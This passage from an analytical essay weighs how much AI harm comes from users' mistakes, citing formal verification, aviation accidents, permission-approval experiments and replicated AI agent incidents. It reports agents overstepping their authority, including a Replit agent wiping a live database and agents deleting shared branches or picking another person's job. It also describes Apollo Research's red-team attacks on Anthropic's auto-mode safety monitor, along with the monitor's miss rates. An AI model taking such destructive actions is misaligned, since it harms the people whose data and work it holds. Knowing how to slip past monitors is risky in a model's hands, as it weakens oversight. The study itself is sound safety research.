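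The gate does nothing about a person who signs the wrong thing. Chepuri and Srivastava write that if an operator confirms the wrong destination, the gate will "faithfully enforce that policy", and that a malicious authorized operator can still sign a harmful mission. The gate also cannot supply a rule that its designers forgot. In an early trial, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission left out that condition, so the gate let the robot return when its battery was not low. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

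For riskier actions, AuthGuard-R can require several people to sign. The proof then guarantees that enough people signed, but not that they judged the action independently. Thomas and Thimbleby describe two nurses who each calculated the rate for a drug pump. The correct rate was 1.2 millilitres an hour, but both got about 28.8, perhaps because neither divided by 24 hours. Since they agreed, they set the pump to that rate, and the patient died. A second signature adds much less protection when the same confusing task leads both people to the same mistake.

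### Proving that no command can do the harm

The database proof doesn't help, because its specification depends on the user being right. An engineer can instead choose a specification that holds whatever the user commands. Interlocks work this way, such as the one that cuts a microwave oven's power when the door opens, so the cook doesn't have to remember to switch it off.

For the database, the rule might be that no sequence of commands can destroy the last restorable copy of any data less than 30 days old. The agent could still remove "orders-live" from use, but the company would have 30 days to notice and restore it. The user's mistake would disrupt work for a morning, and the argument would not have to assume that anybody reads the database's name.

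Moon and Varshney proved something similar about PocketFlow, a small framework that connects language models to software tools. Their proof puts no limits on the model's behaviour and shows that the framework enforces its policy for every action the model could request. They compare this with a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

The guarantee was meant to hold regardless of the AI's intentions, but it also holds regardless of the user's competence. If the policy holds for every action the model can request, it holds for the actions the model requests because a tired employee told it to. That contradicts the third premise, at least for harms the policy forbids.

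The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the proved software, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. It does not cover an employee who can log in to the database directly and delete the backups.

Such a rule also has to block the action, not just trigger a warning. Thomas and Thimbleby distinguish "hard" checks, which block a dangerous value, from "soft" ones, which let the user confirm it. They describe an app for treating burns that gives a soft warning when a user enters a newborn's weight as 4,880 kilograms. A user who believes they typed 4.880 will probably dismiss the warning, and it doesn't appear again. An engineer could prove that the warning always appears the first time without making the baby any safer.

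A hard check could have saved the nurses' patient. The bag held 130 millilitres of a drug meant to last four days, but at 28.8 millilitres an hour it would have been empty in about four and a half hours. A pump programmed with the prescribed duration could have blocked that rate, and an engineer could have proved that it would always block such a mismatch.

Hard checks can also block actions that people need to take. The 30-day rule would be a nuisance, and perhaps illegal, for a company that had to erase a customer's records at once. The operators at Three Mile Island needed the authority to turn down the emergency pumps, although they used it wrongly. An interlock works best when the forbidden state is bad in almost any circumstances, because the check then doesn't depend on what the user is trying to do.

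### Searching for mode confusion

Another method includes the user's beliefs in the mathematical model. The user may have confirmed the wrong database because the screen still showed "test" after the agent had switched to the live system. This would be mode confusion, the same kind of error that pilots made with autothrottles. With this method, engineers can search for it before anyone uses the software.

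*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied the idea to an autopilot. In a simulator, an MD-88 had been levelling off at its assigned altitude when the pilot adjusted its rate of climb. The adjustment cancelled the levelling-off, and the aircraft kept climbing. Rushby wrote one simple description of what the autopilot does and another of what a pilot would expect it to do. A program called a model checker then explored the possible sequences of events and found the one in which the autopilot's behavior differed from what the pilot would expect.

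In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann (2002) added the display and the user's tasks to the comparison. Their method looks for cases in which users mistake the machine's mode, don't know about a change it can make, or expect a change it can't make. A display can leave out a great deal and still pass if the user doesn't need the missing information for the task.

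Both methods rely on the assumption that users act sensibly on what they believe. Bolton and colleagues removed this assumption in a 2012 study. They started from a description of how an operator should do a job, then let the operator skip, repeat or replace a limited number of steps. The model checker searched for any resulting sequence that ended in harm. In their model of a machine like the Therac-25, it found that a single mistake could expose the patient to the high-power beam without the part that normally spreads the beam in place.

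Real devices have faults that a search like this could find. Thomas and Thimbleby tested a syringe pump on which nurses set the dose with arrow keys. If the cursor was on the last digit shown and a nurse pressed "right" to reach the next one, the cursor wrapped around to the hundreds. A nurse trying to enter 0.01 would get 100.0, 10,000 times too much. They argue that formal methods could remove such faults almost automatically. They also prefer the term "use error" because calling it "user error" assigns blame to the user in advance.

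These searches can therefore reduce human error itself, whereas an interlock only blocks its effects. They show that a design contains no trap of a specified kind for users who think or slip in the ways described. But somebody has to describe those users, and real users have many different ideas of how a machine works. The number of combinations also grows so quickly that engineers usually have to simplify their descriptions of both the machine and the person. A language model is far too large to describe in this way, so for an AI agent, engineers could search only the software around the model, such as the permission settings and the confirmation screen.

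The search would find the misleading "test" label, but it would find nothing if the screen was right and the user remembered the wrong name.

### Assuming how people respond

Sometimes a system can't work unless a person acts, so the proof has to assume that the person will. Airliners carry equipment that detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The current system is TCAS, and ACAS X is its successor. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin et al., 2015) works out when ACAS X's advice is safe and proves the result with a theorem prover. "Safe" means that the aircraft never come within about 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

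Their model includes the pilot. After a delay, the pilot has to accelerate the aircraft up or down at some minimum rate until it reaches the advised vertical speed. The designers of TCAS had assumed a delay of five seconds and an acceleration of a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the advice to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, comes 25 seconds before the aircraft would meet. At an acceleration of a quarter of *g*, or about 8 feet per second squared, the climbing aircraft reaches the full rate in about 3 seconds, after gaining about 39 feet.

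| Pilot's response | Time at full rate | Change in height |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs after 5 seconds | 17 seconds | about 460 feet up |
| Climbs after 15 seconds | 7 seconds | about 210 feet up |
| Descends after 5 seconds | 17 seconds | about 460 feet down |

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) compares the assumption with what pilots did. In preliminary radar data from the Boston area, only 13 percent of responses met it. In 63 percent, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 percent they went the opposite way. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger, so the 87 percent of encounters that didn't meet the assumption were not necessarily close to disaster. But a theorem that relied on the designers' assumption would have covered only about one encounter in eight.

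On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The air traffic controller, who was working alone and had noticed the conflict late, told the Russian crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

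The advice from TCAS would have separated the two aircraft if both crews had followed it. The German investigators named the Russian crew's descent and the controller's late reaction as immediate causes. They also found that the international rules about TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the controller's employer had tolerated only one person on duty at night. A valid proof that TCAS separates aircraft when both crews comply would not have applied here, because one crew did not comply, mostly for reasons outside the cockpit.

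Writing down an assumption like this tells engineers exactly what to measure, and they can then change the design to suit the people. For example, they could assume a delay of 15 seconds, which far more pilots would meet, and prove that the system is safe with that delay. The system would then have to give its advice earlier, and so more often when there was no real danger. Regulators can also try to make the assumption true, and after Überlingen they made it clearer that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees. Airbus introduced an autopilot function that flies the manoeuvre by itself, which leaves much less to assume about the pilot.

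### What stays outside

None of these methods covers commands that are harmful only because of what the user intends or what is happening elsewhere. The software can't distinguish a payment to a fraudulent supplier from a payment to an honest one. A hospital robot that takes the right package to the right room may still harm the patient if the doctor changed the prescription an hour ago without telling anyone. Engineers can give the software some of this context by connecting it to the prescription records, but then they have to assume that the records are right. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude the truthfulness of what an agent writes, because they can't define it in terms of actions at the boundary.

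Jackson describes a hospital where staff reloaded the pharmacy's database from a backup tape after an attempt to repair it failed. The tape turned out to be incomplete. The computers showed nothing unusual, but the lists of patients' medicines were wrong throughout the hospital. Nurses noticed, and a senior pharmacist had the lists rebuilt from the previous day's printouts and doctors' handwritten notes. Nobody was harmed. A proof about the dose-checking software would not have helped, because the software would have been checking the wrong doses.

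People can also bypass a component or feed it false information. Thomas and Thimbleby describe a nurse who changed a patient's recorded weight so that the equipment would accept a correct dose it had refused, then forgot to change it back. The false weight could make later checks wrong too.

At a hospital in Panama City in 2001, radiotherapy staff wanted to protect healthy tissue with more than four shielding blocks, but the planning software accepted only four, so they drew several blocks as one. One way of drawing them gave the correct dose, but another gave twice as much. The hospital overdosed 28 patients over several months. A representative of the manufacturer said that, given the input, "our system calculated the correct amount, the correct dose". The same could be true of a proved program. But the need for a fifth block was not unusual, and the software could have accepted one or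 rejected shapes it had no proper rule for.

Proofs can partly cover reconfiguration. Engineers can prove that nobody changes an agent's permissions without two signatures, but not that the change is wise, and somebody still has to decide what the permissions should be. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance among the areas they considered, and formal verification of security properties ninth. These rankings are only opinions, but they fit the example of the music player and the brakes, where correct software enforced a bad decision.

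The third premise is therefore false as stated, but a narrower version still holds. A component proof can't prevent harm from a command that the software can't distinguish from a sound one, or from a decision to work around the component. Nobody knows how much of the residual these cases account for. MacKenzie's 90 percent doesn't measure this share, because it also includes cases involving bad displays.

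### The operator in a safety case

A proof covers only its own component, so the assumptions about people need to go somewhere else. The usual place is the system's safety case. For the database agent, the top claim might be that the company will not permanently lose its orders. Part of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Support | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes only databases that a user has confirmed | Component proof | The deployed software may differ from the model |
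| The agent has no other way to delete data | Review of permissions | An administrator may widen its access later |
| Users confirm only what they mean to delete | Assumption, with trials | Users may approve without reading the name |

The third row puts the operator in plain view. A reader can see that the proof doesn't support it and can ask what does.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to arguments about AI. The method records doubts about any part of an argument, called "defeaters", beside the claims they threaten. Developers can remove a defeater by changing the system or the argument, or leave it open and tell whoever decides on deployment. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the doubts that would most weaken the case, are most likely to be right and need the least work to settle. They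 also want outsiders to look for defeaters, because developers tend to miss flaws in their own systems.

They tried to quantify one part of a case about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to be true. To be 95 percent confident in the whole, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in a claim that depended on uncertain future events, such as how people will behave.

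Suppose one of seven such components is the assumption about users, and the developer is only 90 percent confident in it. If the other six stay at 99.3 percent, confidence in the whole falls to about 86 percent. Perfect proofs of those six would raise it only to 90 percent. The developer would gain more by relying less on the user. If there are backups the agent can't touch, permanent loss requires both a wrong confirmation and a failed backup. Suppose the developer is 95 percent confident that the backups would work. If the two doubts are independent, their product is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent, and confidence in the whole rises to about 95 percent without any improvement in the user or the proofs.

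These numbers are judgments, and Barrett and colleagues found them hard to justify. The company can at least test the doubt about users. It could occasionally show them a harmless request that names the wrong database and count how many approve it. To be 95 percent sure that users approve fewer than one in 100 such requests, it would need about 300 refusals in a row from people who didn't know they were being tested.

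## How authorized users of AI differ from licensed operators

The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that authorized users have roughly the same relationship to AI systems as operators had to machines. Pilots and reactor operators are a small, selected group who do a familiar job with equipment they can't easily change. But more than a billion people use general AI systems, mostly without training, and they choose their own tasks.

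### The comparison, feature by feature

The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each difference on the remaining risk from users, compared with that from operators.

| Feature | Pilots and reactor operators | Users of general AI systems | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | Licences, medical checks, simulator drills | Usually none | Larger |
| Number of people | Few | More than a billion | Larger in total, but not as a share |
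| Tasks | Familiar, with written procedures | Anything the user can ask for in ordinary language | Larger |
| Limits on the equipment | Designers and regulators set them | Users often set them | Larger |
| Stakes of one mistake | Up to hundreds of lives | Usually small and often reversible | Smaller |
| Study of errors | Public investigations | Mostly private company records | Larger for now |
| Response to a bad command | Equipment usually obeys | The system may question, warn or refuse | Smaller |

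Untrained people probably make more mistakes, but practice is not a simple fix. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, average 20 hours a week with it. According to Anthropic data described by The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more of the agent's steps, about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed strategy and now step in only when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the figures don't measure how many problems they miss.

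Total harm depends partly on the number of users. If a billion people each made one harmful mistake every thousand years, they would still make a million a year. But faults in the AI also cause more harm when more people use it, so a large number of users does not by itself increase the share of the risk that comes from their mistakes.

The stakes are usually lower for authorized users than for licensed operators. Most requests to an AI system concern things like an email or a spreadsheet, and the user has time to check the result, whereas a pilot in a stall may have seconds. This advantage shrinks as users give agents access to bank accounts and company databases. Pilots also share the danger of a crash, while a user's mistake may harm only other people.

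AI companies could learn about users' errors faster than aviation learned about pilots' errors, because they can record millions of sessions, including the ones that end well. So far they have published little of this data.

Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences, so the table gives only the likely direction of each.

### Instructions and permissions

Authorized users can contribute to harm by giving a mistaken instruction, granting excessive permissions, approving an action carelessly, or causing harm deliberately.

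Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from the company's internal incident log, of instructions that went wrong. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

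Anthropic blames the agent for acting on a guess, but an investigator with a different stop rule could blame the user for being vague. This ambiguity hardly arises when a pilot sets an altitude of 10,000 feet, because the autopilot doesn't have to interpret the number. Counts of user error in AI will therefore depend on the investigator even more than aviation counts do. The clerk who names the wrong supplier is a clearer case of user error, because the instruction is precise but wrong.

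Excessive permissions are latent errors. Users of AI systems make these errors themselves, whereas in industry latent errors usually came from designers and managers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they effectively allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. Many users of such tools are programmers, so lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

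People outside programming also misjudge permissions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data an assistant should share in various situations, and found that many gave it too much access or too little. The researchers then built a model that predicted people's choices with 85.1 percent accuracy. The model could save users many decisions, but because it learns from their choices, it would also reproduce some of their mistakes.

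Sometimes the interface leaves users little choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they could not withdraw access to a folder within a session after granting it. Calling any resulting harm "user error" would repeat the mistake investigators made about the B-17's levers.

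### Careless approval

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic. A perfectly careful user would approve the same share if only 3 percent of requests were bad, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The safety case for the database agent required about 300 refusals in a row, and testers like these would probably have failed on the first request.

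Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so they tended to miss the same commands as the model.

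Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Real users can be more critical, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may examine plans more carefully because plans come up less often and they can see what is at stake. If so, careless approval depends partly on what users must approve and how often, and designers can change both.

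Setting rules in advance might help users avoid making decisions when tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules in August with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

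One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | User decides every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
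|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions outside the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about such actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap with automatic review was 14.5 points but was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

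The rules did little because people mostly used them to postpone the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 actions outside the task that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at the time. The approval rate is high partly because people who chose "never" for a category no longer received requests about it, but that can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already taken care of safety.

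The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, and nothing real was at stake. Participants may also have wanted some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. But excluding that call, the approval rates are still 32, 40 and 61 percent, in the same order.

The model's review in this experiment only passed doubtful actions to the user, while auto mode can block them. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results. In Yan's study, the model flagged every action that went too far, and people then approved almost half of them.

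In both experiments, the AI, or the researchers posing as it, proposed the bad action and the user did not stop it. Harm from careless approval therefore usually requires failures by both the agent and the user, as when an engine fails and the crew mishandles it. Investigators might well blame the user, but an agent that proposed fewer bad actions would prevent many of these accidents even if users stayed as careless. Excessive permissions also tend to cause harm only when the agent errs or an outsider misleads it.

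### The locked cockpit door

A person can deliberately cause harm with equipment that works properly. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until he was alone in the cockpit, locked the door and flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board (Flying, *Germanwings Final Report Released*).

Airlines had fitted such locks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, according to DW's *Germanwings crash*. The aviation site Code7700 reproduces the investigators' description of how the lock worked:

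1. Someone outside who suspects that the pilots are unconscious enters an emergency code.
2. A signal sounds in the cockpit for 15 seconds.
3. If nobody in the cockpit responds, the door unlocks for five seconds.
4. If someone in the cockpit moves the switch to LOCK during the 15 seconds, the door stays shut.

The code lets the crew into the cockpit if the pilot inside is unconscious, and the switch lets the pilot keep out a hijacker who has learned the code. Both are based on the assumption that whoever is awake in the cockpit should be in control. An engineer could have proved that the door never opens against the LOCK command, and this would have remained true throughout the descent.

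French investigators accepted that the cockpit door had contributed to the crash. But FlightGlobal reported that they considered attacks from outside the greater danger and recommended no change to the door. They argued that no system could prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit, according to Euronews (2016).

Selection and licensing did not prevent the crash either. BEA reports that the co-pilot held a class 1 medical certificate, first issued in 2008 and repeatedly renewed. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that a panel advising the US Federal Aviation Administration found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such crashes. Several airlines began to require two people in the cockpit at all times, but a determined pilot might still overcome or deceive a colleague.

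Like Airbus's counts, most airline accident statistics leave out deliberate acts. Insurance Journal's article, which uses data compiled by Bloomberg, lists four confirmed or suspected cases since 2013:

| Flight | Year | Deaths | Evidence as of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAM Mozambique | 2013 | 33 | Captain locked the co-pilot out |
| Malaysia Airlines 370 | 2014 | 239 | Probably flown off course on purpose; nobody knows by whom |
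| Germanwings 9525 | 2015 | 150 | Investigators found that the co-pilot did it |
| China Eastern | 2022 | 132 | Suspected from preliminary evidence |

From 2012 to 2021, three crashes counted as deliberate acts killed 422 people on Western-built jets, and all other causes killed 1,745. Deliberate acts therefore account for about 19 percent of the deaths, or about 8 percent if the Malaysian flight is not counted as deliberate.

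Deliberate crashes came to account for a larger share of deaths largely because other accidents became rarer. Deaths on Western-built jets fell from 5,005 in 2001–2010 to 1,858 in the following decade. Deaths from deliberate crashes rose over the same period, though there were too few crashes to establish a trend. These crashes are the closest aviation parallel to the harm that the argument about AI predicts will remain as systems become more reliable, because an authorized person causes them and more reliable equipment does not prevent them.

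More recent figures are very uncertain. AirlineRatings' *800 Lives Lost* attributes about 800 deaths between 2014 and 2025 to pilot suicide, but that total depends on investigators finding that the crash of Air India flight 171 was deliberate. They had not finished their report in November 2026, when the Indian government asked for another two to three weeks (Mehta, *Air India AI 171 Crash*). The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board (Xinhua, *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch*, 2026), and there were 394 onboard deaths in all of 2025 (AVweb, *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*). This one finding could therefore change the deliberate share of 2025 deaths by 61 percentage points.

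### Account holders who mean harm

The AI counterpart of the Germanwings co-pilot is a person with a valid account who asks for help with a fraud or a cyberattack. A password only keeps strangers out of the account, and a confirmation screen won't stop a user who means to make the request.

AI companies can't select their users the way airlines select pilots. If a billion people used AI and only one in a million wanted to do serious harm, that would be 1,000 people. Most of them would lack the means, because a chatbot account doesn't let its user do as much damage as a pilot could do with an airliner. But the danger each of them poses grows as AI systems become more capable and receive wider permissions.

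Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, which let users control what their agents may do. Most protect a well-meaning user from a fallible agent or from outsiders who mislead it, and only one addresses malicious users. Eleven express their rules formally, but none includes a proof that the software enforces them correctly.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the survey covers only permissions that users set, and developers have other defences against misuse, such as training a model to refuse. Still, Michael and Roesner identify a real difficulty with agents that serve many people. For example, one customer's wishes must not determine what a customer service agent may do with the company's records.

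According to Barrett and colleagues, a developer can argue in a safety case that a system is unable to do a given harm, that it is able to but is under effective control, or that it is trustworthy enough not to. Nobody could make the first argument about an airliner, because any airliner that can land can also be flown into the ground. A developer can make it about a weak AI model, but the developer of a more capable model has to make one of the other two. Both are harder to make when a legitimate request looks like a criminal one, as when a security tester and a thief ask for the same attack code.

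### When the system questions or refuses its user

Airline pilots have the final say over their aircraft. Benjamin Berman, a former accident investigator quoted in Insurance Journal, supports this but accepts that it allows a pilot "to do whatever they want". Flight-envelope protection is a limited exception. An AI system can go much further by asking what the user means, warning about the consequences or declining to act.

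Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. An agent that asks which branches to delete can prevent a vague instruction from causing damage. However, the figure doesn't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments. A user who gets many questions may also answer them as carelessly as the testers answered permission requests.

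A language model that can refuse requests can also prevent some mistakes that an interlock proved correct can't. The interlock follows a fixed rule, while the model can compare the requested action with the whole conversation. If a clerk has been discussing one supplier all morning and then asks the agent to pay another, the model may detect the mismatch, though nobody can guarantee that it will.

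In Anthropic's test of an early version of auto mode, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. One user's request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, did not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. The software couldn't determine what the user wanted, which is the same difficulty that limits proofs.

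A system that refused too often would be useless, but auto mode blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. A wrong refusal could matter much more in an emergency. MCAS on the 737 MAX showed how dangerous it can be for equipment to override people because of a faulty sensor reading.

Refusal is weakest against people who mean harm, since they control much of what the system knows about them. A thief can claim to be a security tester. Auto mode has some "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, and a deployer can add others that apply even if an employee asks. But Anthropic notes that users can switch out of auto mode or run the command themselves. A hard deny will probably stop a careless user, but it will stop a determined one only if the deployer has also blocked those workarounds.

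### When the system replaces its user

Auto mode also takes over some of the user's job of checking actions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, so many users no longer approve each action. If a dangerous command gets through, the mistake now belongs to the developer that built the check or the deployer that configured it.

Replacing the human reviewer reduces risk if the replacement makes fewer harmful mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 dangerous commands got past the testers and 116 got past auto mode, about an eighth as many. Agents may also attempt more once nobody has to approve each step. At companies that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25 percent more code changes, which would offset only a small part of the improvement. But Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier article that for someone who reviews every action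 carefully, the change is "arguably a regression".

The value of a person's approval also depends on what that person knows. The testers' approval added little because the danger was visible in the command itself, and a model could detect it too. But a user may be the only one who knows that a supplier has changed its bank account or that a colleague still needs an old file. Leaving that user out of the decision removes the chance to catch the mistake.

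Replacing users' own care with a shared check can also concentrate risk. One person's carelessness seldom affects a stranger's files, but a gap in a shared check affects everyone who relies on it, much as one maintenance error disabled both generators at South Texas. An attacker who finds the gap can use it repeatedly.

On the other hand, a developer can fix a shared check for everyone at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7 percent of these attacks, down from 12 percent. Training hundreds of millions of people to read permission requests more carefully would take far longer, and the improvement might not last through a long session.

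If agents take over more of the work, less of the remaining risk will come from the person who presses "approve" and more from the people who build and configure agents. That would bring AI closer to the industrial records, in which organizations contributed more to accidents than operators did. The danger of deliberate harm would shift in the same direction, because an employee with the authority to change a check for every user could do much more damage than a single account holder. Defences against intruders would not stop either of them.

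## What AI incident records show so far

If mistaken users already cause much of the harm from AI agents, there should be many incidents like the clerk's, in which an agent correctly carries out a wrong instruction. The main studies don't show how common these incidents are, because the researchers were looking for agents that misbehaved.

### Sixty-two incidents without an attacker

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that collects reports of agent incidents and rebuilds the incidents offline to test what caused them. AI agents do most of the work, including searching for reports, checking each one against the most detailed source available and labelling its cause.

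The system found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and verified 244 of them. Of those, 199 were eligible for rebuilding because they resulted from an action the agent chose and the researchers could reproduce them without training a model.

Of these, 72 caused harm in real use. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, and the other 38 came from developers' own evaluations or from reports on attack campaigns. Attackers were involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations but in only 10 of the 72 real-world incidents. In the other 62 real-world incidents, an agent doing its assigned task missed an ordinary hazard, such as a set of software tests that used the same database as the live website. The most common harm was lost data, which occurred in 32 of the 72 incidents.

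The strong conclusion about AI is true only if users cause more harm than intruders, so the small number of attackers in the records somewhat supports it. But the records may undercount attacks, because a company may never notice a careful theft of data, or may keep quiet about it, while a deleted database is hard to miss. The 62 incidents are also not necessarily users' mistakes.

The eligible incidents from 2025 include 13 without an attacker, and those from January to October 2026 include 77. Incidents with an attacker increased much less, from 50 to 59. These are counts rather than rates, so the increases may partly reflect wider use of agents or more interest from reporters.

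### Rebuilding an incident

News stories usually describe the damage and leave the cause uncertain. ROGUE-AI therefore builds two versions of each scene, one with the hazard blamed in the report and a matched control without it. The same model then works through both several times, and:

effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

One of the rebuilt incidents took place in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software firm Replit deleted a company's live database. In the rebuilt version, a user reports a broken search function during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The project's tests recreate a table in a database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of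 the 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database.

The researchers built 108 such replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each version. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in harm.

| Model | All 108, with the hazard | All 108, controls | The 48 without an attacker, with the hazard | The 48 without an attacker, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
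| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 0% |

The reported harm occurred in 96 of the 108 replications, or 89 percent. Only 57 of these came from the main runs with the five models in the table. The other 39 came from runs with older or weaker models or an adjusted scene, for example one that gave the agent more turns.

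The controls are good evidence that the blamed hazards mattered. But they don't show that the agent was without fault, because when an accident needs two failures, correcting either one prevents it. Better-informed agents often avoided the same hazards. In replications that a model had repeatedly failed, the researchers followed each tool output with a note naming the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, and the other models in at most 62 percent, compared with 83 to 98 percent when a note of the same length didn't mention the hazard.

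People had usually created the hazard. Somebody let the tests use the live database, for example, probably long before the agent ran them. Many of the 62 incidents may therefore involve a latent error by a developer, a deployer or the user.

Asking for confirmation before risky actions prevented all the harm in the 27 runs per model that tried it, but the "user" was a program that approved only actions the task called for. Real people are much less careful. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Confirmation makes safety depend on the user's answer, and if the answer is wrong, an investigator can call the result user error. Confirmation also reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.6-luna completed, from 40 percent (94 of 234) without any defence to 26 percent (7 of 27).

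### What the counting rule leaves out

These figures can't show what share of incidents involved human error, because the eligibility rule requires the agent to make a harmful choice of its own. A case would probably not count if the clerk named the wrong supplier and the agent paid as instructed, or if a person acted on an agent's bad advice. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, linked a crash of Amazon's retail website to "inaccurate advice" that an agent had taken from an old wiki. If an engineer followed that advice, the crash falls outside the rule, even though both the agent and the engineer contributed.

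The labels also omit some human errors in the counted incidents. If a report gave several causes, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision. An incident in which an agent deleted the wrong database would be labelled "wrong target" even if the user's instructions were unclear. The American road survey has a similar written stop rule, but it stops at the driver, while this one stops at the agent.

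The engineer Alexey Grigorev's account shows what this can leave out. He was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data. According to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had confused the agent about what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes without his usual checks. ROGUE-AI files the incident under "wrong target", but Grigorev treats it largely as user error.

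The two most common causes of real-world harm both leave room for this kind of disagreement. "Wrong target" accounts for 23 of the 72 incidents, and "unchecked authority" for another 21. In the second group, the agent did roughly what somebody asked, but used authority somebody had given it to take a drastic step that would normally need a confirmation or a limit. The table shows how much the share attributed to people could change if an analyst traced these incidents one step further back.

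| What counts as human error | Incidents | Share of 72 |
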